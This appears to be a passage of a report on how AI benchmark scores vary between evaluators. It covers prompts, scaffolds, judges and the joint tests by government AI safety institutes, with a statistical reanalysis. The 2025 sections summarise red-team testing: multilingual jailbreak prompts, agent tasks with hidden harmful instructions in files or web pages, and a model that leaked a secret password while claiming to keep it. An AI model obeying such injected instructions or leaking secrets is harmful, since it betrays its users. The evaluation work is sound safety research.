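Answer format is one such choice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a virology test that asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question and reported 59 per cent for both its o3 model and the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked for every correct answer and got 44 per cent for o3 and 35 per cent for o1. Both scores were lower in the harder format, and a difference between the models appeared. Format may not explain the whole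 change, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

Prompts and other settings can change a score even when the format is fixed. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests by the research group Epoch AI in which one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on configuration.

Scores can also disagree because the scoring formulas differ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) calculated it in two common ways from the same Llama-2-7B predictions. Dividing the total error by the number of tokens gave 5.47, and dividing it by the number of words gave 8.79.

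The company that runs the model can also affect the result. Blackwell and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft and 90 times through OpenAI, and got averages of 83.3 and 84.0 per cent. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.013). According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found larger effects with recent models, and the choice of provider caused the widest swings in its results. Quantisation may explain part of this, but outsiders usually can't see what precision a provider uses, so it is hard to separate its effect from those of other software differences.

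For agents, Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on performance. Changing it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Scaffolds can also reverse a comparison between models. Batzner and colleagues give these percentages for two Anthropic models on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research:

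| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Claude Code | 42.2 | 77.8 |

An evaluator would have thought the newer model slightly worse using only CORE-Agent, but far better using only Claude Code. The percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 45, so the score fell by four tasks with CORE-Agent, which could easily be chance, but rose by 16 tasks with Claude Code.

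A limit on the number of tokens can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) includes this limit in its definition of a score, along with the test version, the protocol and the judge. Evaluators seldom state the limit, so its typical effect is hard to estimate from published scores.

A model judge adds both random and systematic variation. Repeating the grading will reveal a judge that gives the same answer different scores. To detect one that consistently scores too high, the evaluator needs another judge or some human graders.

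### How often published scores disagree

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its software first matched different names for the same model, benchmark or scoring rule. Of the resulting 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party, so nobody can calculate a spread between evaluators for those pairs.

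When several organisations report the same model on the same benchmark with the same scoring rule, the software takes the highest and lowest scores and flags the group if

(highest − lowest) ÷ (range of the scale) > 0.05

The software's 5 per cent threshold is a share of the whole scale, not of the score. On a scale from 0 to 100, it passes scores of 50 and 54 but flags 50 and 56. It also passes 2 and 6, although one is three times the other. The software flagged 94 of 181 such groups of scores (51.9 per cent).

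The threshold does not account for chance. On SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two single runs would differ by more than 5 points only about 2 per cent of the time. On a test of 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers exceeds the threshold. A group with five organisations is also more likely to exceed it than a group with two, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of results.

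Reuel and colleagues also report that only 7.2 per cent of the pairs with more than one party had a flagged score. They treat this as equivalent to the higher figure, but the denominators are very different. About 900 pairs had several parties, and the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of them. The software evidently had no scores to compare for most of the rest, so 7.2 per cent probably understates the disagreement. One likely reason it had none is that organisations use different scoring rules. HELM's result for GPT-4o on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, for example, stays under a rule called "COT correct" and is not grouped with the ordinary accuracy scores.

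The 51.9 per cent does not describe AI scores in general, because the 181 groups are not a random sample. Organisations tend to test famous models on popular benchmarks, and the collection over-represents leading models and English-language benchmarks. Organisations may also be more likely to publish a second result when it differs from the first, which would make disagreement look more common. But popular benchmarks have well-tested code, and a website may copy a developer's figure, so that one measurement counts twice. Both would make disagreement look less common. It is hard to tell which effects are larger.

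The software also makes mistakes. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, it had identified 98.3 per cent of models correctly, but only 86.7 per cent of scoring rules and 77.4 per cent of benchmarks. It can report a false disagreement by treating two benchmarks as one, or miss a real disagreement by splitting one benchmark into two. It flagged Llama 3.2's scores on MMLU-Pro, which were 20.9 per cent from Hugging Face and 61.8 per cent from Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The software also found scores from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

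Epoch AI's tests suggest less disagreement. It compared its own scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with those reported by several developers for their best models. It found that most of the scores were close, and concluded that developers rarely overstate their results systematically. However, GPQA is a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, so it leaves evaluators fewer decisions than an agent test does.

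A large number of results may come from few independent evaluators. Costa collected 71 quantitative results often used to track progress in AI, and 52 of them came from one programme at METR, a non-profit evaluator. Any bias in that programme could affect all 52.

### Rerunning the same tests

Batzner and colleagues built a common format and a public repository for evaluation results, which had more than 200,000 entries by May 2026. To test it, they reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models and compared their scores with Stanford's, question by question. This mainly checks reproducibility in the machine-learning sense, since they used the same recipes. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. Most scores in those 39 agreed, and they could explain the largest exceptions.

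In the three comparisons that failed, the model had to decide whether two product listings described the same item. Both sides had 1,000 questions, numbered identically, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of a common data-handling library had reordered the rows, so the same random seed picked different products. An evaluator who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

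Stanford's records for Pythia-6.9B on a reasoning test contained only empty answers, all marked zero. The model had begun each answer with a line break, and HELM's instructions were to stop at the first one. The rerun produced text and scored above zero. Stanford's request had probably gone through an outside provider, while the rerun used a local copy of the model.

A test of factual knowledge matched on about 92 per cent of scores for all three models. It used a temperature of 1, so some disagreement was inevitable. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability

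p² + (1 − p)²

This is 50 per cent when p is 0.5 and about 92 per cent when p is 0.04 or 0.96. The runs differed slightly because Stanford's records contained one answer per question and the rerun had five.

Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspect the software that ran the model caused them, but cannot rule out a different copy of the weights, quantisation or other causes. The test used small models answering single questions with a shared program, which are about the most favourable conditions for agreement. Since agreement was good under those conditions, the largest gaps in the public record probably come more from differences between protocols than from chance.

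### Why most gaps have no known cause

Explaining a gap between two scores requires knowing how the evaluations differed. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result was reported with its temperature and token limit, and, for agent tests, the scaffold software, the plan and the limits on the run. At least one item was missing for 96.5 per cent of results, with the token limit missing for 95.6 per cent and the temperature for 93.9 per cent. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, developers' entries included none of the basic settings and outsiders' entries included 16.6 per cent of them.

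The collectors may have introduced some of these gaps, since software that reads a ranking will miss settings described only in a PDF. But detailed reports by developers are incomplete too. Reed and colleagues checked three from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two analysts judged most of the tests separately, and the companies could object before the results were final. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. One of those seven was a full account of elicitation, which a second evaluator would need to repeat the test. The researchers had chosen some of the most detailed reports available, so other developers' reports were probably less complete.

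*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a collection of more than 70 tests that volunteers rewrote for a common program. The volunteers check that their scores are within 5 per cent of the original. Larger differences are fairly common, and Abbas and colleagues attribute them to unpublished details, such as the temperature or the exact service used. The check is also rather noisy, because volunteers often run only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions to save money. With 100 questions and a true score of 70 per cent, a perfect copy of the test would miss by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time.

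In October 2024, Anthropic reported a score of 65 per cent for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55 per cent, plus or minus 3. Epoch thinks the settings were different, but says evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature, so the exact cause is hard to determine. Even if the prompt, temperature and token limit each had only two plausible values, there would be eight combinations to try, and more than one might give 65 per cent.

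Hugging Face could explain LLaMA's two scores because the model and all three programs were public, so it could keep the model fixed and change only the program. An outsider can't do either when the model is closed and the protocol is unpublished. But the government institutes that compared their mathematics scores in 2024 could ask one another about their methods.

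## The first joint test by government institutes, November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model in October and November 2024. Their experts met every week and could read one another's code. The institutes wanted results in time for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which opened in San Francisco on 20 November. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET* from that day, the test was meant to explore the methodological problems of joint testing. Nobody set criteria in advance for a satisfactory result, so this was an interlaboratory comparison but not a proficiency test.

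The Network's other seven members also gave some input. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classified every institute's role in the Network's joint tests, but found no record of what each of the seven did in this one.

### The model, the tests and the software

The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Meta released a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports scores on the mathematics test of 89.0 per cent for the base version and 96.8 per cent for the instruct version. The Network's report does not specify which version the institutes tested, but their final scores suggest it was the instruct version.

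The mathematics test was GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* quotes one problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to work out how much she earns a day, which is $18.

The second test, SQuAD2.0, gives the model a passage and a question about it. For about half of the questions, the passage does not contain the answer, and the model should say so. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives an example in which the passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whales and, shortly afterwards, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the name of the treaty, which the passage never gives, and a careless reader will answer with the name of the act. The institutes used this test to see how readily the model "hallucinates", or makes up a plausible answer.

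Only the American institute ran the third test, MMMLU, which puts multiple-choice questions in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team gave the model worked examples in English whatever the language of the question, and Network members thought examples in each language might help. There was no score from a second institute that might have revealed the effect of this choice.

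The Network's members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that good models already scored close to the maximum. They used these benchmarks anyway because they wanted to study the process of testing together, not to learn anything new about Llama.

The institutes used two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot. The British institute wrote Inspect and released its code in 2024, as UK AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* announced. Its users combine a dataset, a procedure for prompting the model and a "scorer" that marks the answers. The package now includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*. The AI Verify Foundation made Moonshot. Its users write "recipes", which contain datasets, prompt templates and scoring rules, and a "connector" links the recipes to the model.

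Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, list Moonshot as Singapore's tool and Inspect as the UK's. Error bars suggest that the US institute also used Inspect, though this is less clear. Inspect calculates them by default, and the US and UK institutes published them while Singapore did not. If both used Inspect, any fault in it could have affected both institutes' results.

### The results

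The institutes had agreed on the model and the public tests. For GSM8K they also had a common approach, in which the prompt included eight worked examples and the model reasoned step by step. Each team wrote its own prompts and chose settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, and kept a record of its choices. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gives these results:

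| Institute | GSM8K prompt | GSM8K score (%) | SQuAD2.0 prompt | SQuAD2.0 score (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Eight examples, the same as the American ones | 89.9, later 96.2 | Four examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Eight examples | 94.8 ± 0.6 | No examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | Eight examples | 96.4 ± 0.5 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

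Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had used the same examples. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found two causes. Their programs used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text, a step known as parsing, and the teams had set different token limits.

Either can lower a score on a question like the one about Janet's eggs. Suppose the model calculates that nine eggs are left, then reaches the token limit. Software that looks for a final line beginning with "ANSWER" will find none and mark the question wrong. Inspect treats a missing answer line this way, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers*. Or the model might finish with "$18.00", which a strict text comparison would not match with "18". Step-by-step reasoning makes the model more likely to reach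 the token limit because the answers are longer.

A reader cannot detect either fault from a total score of 89.9 per cent, but can see in a transcript that a calculation stops halfway or that a correct answer received no credit. The Network did not publish the transcripts or say how many questions each fault affected. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) gives the size of the test as 1,319 questions. If Singapore used them all, the number of answers marked wrong fell from about 133 to 50. Faults in the evaluation therefore caused more than 60 per cent of the model's apparent mistakes.

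On SQuAD2.0, the teams wrote different prompts to see how much the differences would affect scores. The Americans also spent extra time improving theirs. They scored 9.4 points higher than the British and 5.2 points higher than the Singaporeans.

SQuAD2.0 scores are sensitive to wording. For a question that has an answer, the score is F1, which measures how much the words of the reply overlap with those of the reference answer. If the reference is "Migratory Bird Conservation Act" and the model replies "Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929", four of the reply's six words are in the reference, so precision is 0.67. All four words of the reference are in the reply, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.8. A correct 16-word sentence containing the name of the act would score only 0.4. For a question without an answer, the model gets 1 for declining to answer and 0 for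 anything else.

A model that refused every question would therefore score about 50, and a total score does not show how often the model invented answers. The British 73.3 could mean that the model scored 90 on the answerable questions and invented answers to 43 per cent of the others, or that it gave wordy answers, scored 60 on the answerable questions and invented answers to only 13 per cent of the others. The American prompt may have made the model more cautious, more concise or better at reading, but the published scores don't show which.

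### The scores as laboratory results

The institutes did not publish a statistical comparison of their scores. The calculations below are new and apply the methods of measurement laboratories to the published figures.

The standard deviation across institutes on GSM8K was about 3.4 percentage points with Singapore's first result and about 0.9 with its revised result. On SQuAD2.0, it was 4.7 percentage points.

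The Network's report does not define its ± figures, but their size gives a strong clue. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For the British GSM8K score, p is 0.948 and n is 1,319, so the formula gives 0.61 percentage points. For the American score, it gives 0.51. The published figures are 0.6 and 0.5, so they are very probably standard errors from the sampling of questions. For SQuAD2.0, with n set to the 11,873 questions in its development set, the formula gives 0.41 for the British score and 0.35 for the American one, close to the published 0.4 and 0.3.

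In Meta's paper, the same ± sign marks a 95 per cent interval, which is about twice as wide. Meta also warns that its intervals understate the real variation, because the choice of questions is not its only source.

The table gives the absolute value of the En score for each pair of institutes, with doubled standard errors as the expanded uncertainties. A value above 1 counts as a disagreement. Singapore published no error bars, so its standard errors come from the formula. They are 0.83 for its first GSM8K score, 0.53 for the revised one and 0.38 for SQuAD2.0.

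| Pair | GSM8K, first results | GSM8K, final results | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| US and Singapore | 3.4 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| UK and Singapore | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

All three pairs of institutes clearly disagreed on SQuAD2.0. On GSM8K, Singapore's first score disagreed with both of the others, but its revised score agreed with both. The difference between the American and British GSM8K scores is so close to the limit for agreement that rounding in the published figures could put it on either side.

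The SQuAD2.0 verdict is hard to overturn by widening the error bars. The development questions come from only 35 articles, so they are not independent, and an error bar that ignores this can be too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test but increased it by only 10 per cent on another. Tripling the error bars here would still leave an En of 3.1 between the American and British scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that were true here, the En for the same pair would be between 3.8 and 5.6.

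### Why sharing the questions matters

The published error bars describe how much a score might change if someone drew a new set of similar questions, which makes them the wrong ones for comparing institutes. All three institutes used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised all three scores together and left the differences much the same. Similarly, three chemists measuring the same bottle of water don't need to allow for differences between bottles.

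NIST's *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The ordinary standard error suits accuracy on all such questions but is too wide for accuracy on the fixed set. For comparing two scores on the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, then the standard error of those differences. He meant the method for comparing models, but it works just as well for comparing two institutes' results on one model.

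When every answer is simply right or wrong, only the questions on which the institutes got different results affect this calculation. Suppose b questions were wrong only in the British run and c only in the American run. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The British score implies about 69 wrong answers and the American score about 48, a difference of 21. How convincing that difference is depends on how many questions were wrong in both runs:

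| Wrong in both runs | Wrong only in the British run | Wrong only in the American run | Standard error (points) | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 48 | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 39 | 18 | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 0.34 | 4.6 |

A ratio above 2 is usually taken as evidence of a real difference. The first row is very unlikely, because the model, the questions and the answer key were the same. Some questions are also faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that about 5 per cent of GSM8K questions contain errors. One problem, for example, starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. A model that fails such a question in one run will probably fail it in another.

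So there was probably a small real difference between the American and British evaluations even after the debugging. The worked examples are one possible cause, since the report mentions a shared set only for the American and Singaporean institutes, whose final scores differ by 0.2 points. But with only three institutes, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. The institutes have the transcripts, so they could count the shared errors and do the calculation properly.

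None of the institutes published repeated runs, so nobody can subtract the repeat error from the spread between institutes, as chemists do when comparing laboratories. The published error bars can't substitute for the repeat error because they mostly reflect variation between questions.

### How little three institutes can establish

With only three results, and assuming normally distributed differences between institutes, the 95 per cent interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate:

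| Test | Standard deviation (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 3.4 | 1.8 to 21 |
| GSM8K, final results | 0.9 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 to 30 |

The upper limits are unrealistic for scores that can't exceed 100, but they show how little the data rule out. The two intervals for GSM8K overlap considerably, so the fall from 3.4 to 0.9 is weak evidence on its own that debugging helped, but the teams also found specific faults in the code.

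Three institutes are also too few to show how common such faults are. One of the three had a serious fault in its first GSM8K evaluation, or one that the others could see. If institutes make such mistakes independently, one case in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. The three were also hardly typical, because two came from the countries that produced the software, and the institutes chose a familiar test for which many people had already published code.

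Agreement on GSM8K is also weak evidence that evaluators would agree on harder tests. When a model gets about 96 per cent of questions right, evaluators have few wrong answers to disagree about. When an agent solves only half of its tasks, differences in prompts, tools and time limits can change the score much more.

### Repairable faults and different protocols

The disagreements on the two tests had different kinds of causes. On GSM8K, all three institutes meant to measure how many problems the model could solve by reasoning step by step. If Singapore's software gave no credit for a correct answer, or stopped the model before it had finished, it failed to measure this. Once the teams saw the transcripts, they could fix the code, and Singapore had no reason to defend its old score.

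SQuAD2.0 had no comparable problem to fix. The British score measures Llama's reading comprehension with basic instructions, and the American score measures it with detailed instructions and time to reason. Both can be correct because the result is a method-defined measurand, like dietary fibre. An average of the three scores would not describe the model's performance under any of the three prompts.

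Someone who needs a score has to decide which of these quantities matters. A regulator worried about what a skilled user could get from the model should probably prefer the American approach. A company that plans to use the model with a short, simple prompt would learn more from the British one. The Network also says in its report that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test, and it recommends reporting a range of scores across different levels of effort.

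The transcripts can help separate the two kinds of disagreement. If the model gave the same correct answer in both runs and only one program accepted it, the scoring is at fault. If the model gave different answers because the evaluators asked in different ways, the disagreement comes from the protocols. A token limit is harder to classify. It was a fault in this exercise because it interrupted reasoning that the institutes had meant to allow, but a company that pays for every token might reasonably want to know how many problems the model can solve in 100 tokens.

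Temperature is another setting that can change what an evaluation measures. Miller gives the example of a set of true-or-false questions where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to certainty. With ordinary random sampling, the model would average 67 per cent. At temperature zero, it would correctly answer every question where its chance was above one half, and score 75 per cent. Two institutes using these different settings could therefore report scores 8 points apart without either making a mistake.

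The SQuAD2.0 comparison can't show which part of the American prompt raised the score. The American and British tests differed in both instructions and reasoning, and perhaps in software settings. The Singaporean test differed from the British one in using four examples, but probably also in using Moonshot. Any of the three might also have had a scoring fault, since the Network describes joint debugging only for GSM8K. To separate these effects, each institute could have run all three prompts, for a total of nine evaluations. If the scores then changed with the prompt but hardly at all with the institute, the prompts would be responsible. The six extra evaluations would not have been much work, because the model was open and the scoring rule was automatic.

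### A result revised after comparison

Singapore changed its GSM8K score after seeing the other two teams' scores, which the rules for key comparisons would rarely allow. There are good reasons to accept the correction. The faults were specific, all three teams examined the code and transcripts, and the Network published the old score beside the new one. The exercise was also meant to find such problems, and leaving the error in place would have taught the institutes less about testing models.

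But the final agreement is much weaker evidence than if the three scores had matched the first time. People tend to look hardest for faults in the result that stands out, and to stop looking when it no longer does. Suppose the American and British software had both accepted some wrong answers and so scored the model two points too high. The teams would still have looked hardest at Singapore's low score, and Singapore's team might have kept adjusting its software until the score matched the others. Reading all three sets of transcripts should have reduced this risk, but the Network does not say how thoroughly the teams checked answers that the software had marked as correct.

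Meta's score of 96.8 per cent, also obtained with eight examples and step-by-step reasoning, gives some support to the revised result. But Meta published it in July 2024, three months before the exercise began, so the institutes could have known roughly what to expect. Meta also has a commercial interest in a high score. It estimates that 41 per cent of GSM8K overlaps with the model's training text, and that this overlap raised the base version's score by 1.3 points. Any such gain would raise all the institutes' scores alike.

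The standard deviation of 3.4 points is a better guide than 0.9, though still a very rough one, to how far institutes might differ if each published its first result on such a test. These three institutes reached 0.9 after working together for several weeks. Most readers of an evaluation see the work of a single evaluator that had no such help, so the larger figure is more relevant to them.

After the exercise, the Network discussed having institutes register their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results. Registration would make later changes visible, but it would not have prevented Singapore's error, because a team can unknowingly register a faulty program. The three institutes could have checked the repair more rigorously by freezing their software, running it on questions none of them had used, and submitting their scores before seeing the others'.

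## The multilingual and agent exercises of 2025

The Network held two more joint exercises in 2025, both much larger than the pilot. In the pilot, three institutes had each measured the same model and published their own scores. In 2025 the members mostly divided the work, with one institute running the models while others translated the questions or graded the answers. This let them cover many more languages and tasks, but produced much less evidence about how far institutes' results differ.

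### Ten languages and a single run

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) summarises the work, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

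The members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The members produced about 6,000 new translations, though some languages got only part of the set.

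Singapore ran both models in all ten languages with its Moonshot software. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Speakers of each language then graded the same responses, and their verdicts overrode the third model's. On average across the languages, the speakers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

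Japan also reran the Japanese prompts, and Australia reran the Mandarin ones. They used Singapore's settings, but their inference environments (the hardware and software that run a model) were slightly different. These reruns could have shown how much a score changes depending on which institute runs the test, but neither publication gives a figure for the difference. Japan's chapter of the full report gives success rates for jailbreaking attempts in Japanese of 63.7 per cent against one model and 33 per cent against the other, but does not specify whether these came from Japan's run or Singapore's.

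The members also published no figure for repeatability. They ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice, found the results consistent enough, and based everything else on a single run. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a 3-point gap between two languages is more than chance.

### A different grader for each language

Comparisons between languages also depend on who did the grading. Canada's institute graded Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu; Kenya's graded Kiswahili; and Korea's graded Korean. If Korean responses look less safe than Kiswahili ones, the model may behave worse in Korean, or the Korean graders may be stricter.

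Vij and colleagues compared the verdict on each prompt with the verdict on its English version. They attribute more than 80 per cent of the differing verdicts to real differences in what the model wrote, which leaves up to a fifth that could be due to the graders. In one case, the English and French responses to a question about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French grader thought them detailed enough to act on. Korea's chapter lists 98 jailbreaking attempts that worked only in Korean because the model responded differently, and another 19 that seemed to work only in Korean because of how people had graded the responses.

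The translated prompts were also not quite the same test items, as if the organiser of a chemistry comparison had sent each laboratory a slightly different sample. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. Another prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. The Canadian grader applied Canadian law, under which the prompt no longer tested misuse.

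### How often the model judge disagreed with people

The judge and the human graders disagreed most in Japanese (18.9 per cent of cases) and Telugu (15.0 per cent). The rates were 10.6 per cent for Mandarin, 8.9 for Farsi, 8.3 for French and 6.7 for Korean, and no more than 5 per cent for the other four languages. It is not entirely clear which verdicts these figures cover. According to France's chapter, the judge and the human graders disagreed about whether a response was acceptable in only 3 per cent of cases, but about whether it was a refusal in 8 per cent.

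The most common cause was a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the judge often accepted. The judge could also miss plain failures. In one French test, the model had instructions to keep the password "Delta012" secret. When asked for the password, the model replied that it could not reveal it but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the secret.

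Japan's chapter gives enough detail to see the pattern in one set of 400 prompts, which did not include jailbreaking. Adding together the two models' responses gives these totals:

| | Graders accepted | Graders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 689 | 59 |
| Judge rejected | 0 | 52 |

The judge rejected 6.5 per cent of the responses as unacceptable, and the human graders rejected 13.9 per cent. They agreed on 93 per cent of the responses, but because most responses were acceptable, they would have agreed on 81 per cent even if each had rejected the same proportion at random. The judge missed 59 of the 111 responses that the graders rejected, or 53 per cent. An institute that relied on this judge alone would therefore have under-reported unacceptable responses. More prompts would not have fixed this, because every error the judge made was a failure to reject.

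The zero in the table calls for some caution because, according to Japan's chapter, the graders could see which model had written each response and what the judge had decided. If the judge had rejected a response, a grader might have been reluctant to accept it. Korea's chapter mentions that the judge's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider. The published rates therefore probably understate how often independent graders would have disagreed with the judge, though nobody measured by how much.

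The human graders' verdicts, which served as the correct answers, were also uncertain. Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator, so there is no figure for disagreement between people in those languages, and the 15.0 per cent for Telugu may not be due entirely to the judge.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

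In July 2025 the Network published the results of its third exercise, which tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. Nine members took part, not including the United States.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks and again ran the main tests. Two models, A and B, each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages using simulated tools, such as a program that pretends to send email. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden harmful instruction. The rest were harmless but unclear or risky, such as posting a list of messages when one of them included a password. A model passed by refusing the harmful tasks, not acting on the hidden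 instructions and handling the unclear or risky requests safely. On average, Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and Model B about 23 per cent.

This exercise used two judges, C and D. After the complaints about the previous exercise, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet, though graders could still consult them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with humans of about 23 per cent for Judge C and 28 per cent for Judge D. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

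These rates are higher than in the February exercise, but the models, tasks and languages had changed. Grading an agent is also harder, because the grader has to follow a series of actions as well as the final answer. When an agent began a fraudulent task and then stopped to ask the user a question, for example, human graders tended to fail it for having started, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

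A judge can also get the overall score right while being wrong about many of the tasks. Japan's chapter compares human verdicts with one judge's for each type of task. Converting its percentages for one model in English back into numbers of tasks gives the following:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by graders | Passed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a hidden harmful instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
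| Harmless but unclear or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge was too lenient on harmful requests and too strict on hidden instructions, but the errors happened to cancel. Both overall pass rates were 56.4 per cent, although the verdicts must have differed on at least 30 tasks. Comparing only average scores would not have revealed these errors.

The national chapters also allow an unplanned comparison of institutes. Australia, Japan and Korea each checked Singapore's grading of the English transcripts. Several chapters report different overall pass rates for Model A in English. Canada's gives 57.1 per cent, Korea's 59.5 and France's 60, while Japan's figures work out at 56.4. For Model B on the 25 unclear or risky requests, Australia's chapter gives 12 per cent (three tasks) and Japan's 28 per cent (seven tasks). The chapters may have used different versions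 of the grades, or dealt differently with tasks that graders considered impossible to assess. All the institutes had the same transcripts, so the differences came only from grading and arithmetic.

Tasks that were impossible to assess also affect the judges' figures. Seah and colleagues exclude them and report that Judge C's highest disagreement rate in any language was 36 per cent. Australia's chapter reports rates in Mandarin of 34 per cent for fraud and 52 per cent for leaks, which would average about 43 per cent. The chapter attributes this partly to the human graders having marked more tasks as impossible to assess, so it probably counted those tasks as disagreements.

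### Common baselines in the cybersecurity strand

The UK led the cybersecurity strand, in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of the three members that ran the agents.

The institutes tested two more open models, E and F, on the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. Both contain "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 mostly easier ones. To make sure their set-ups were consistent, the institutes first ran baselines at a temperature of 0.7, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied different settings.

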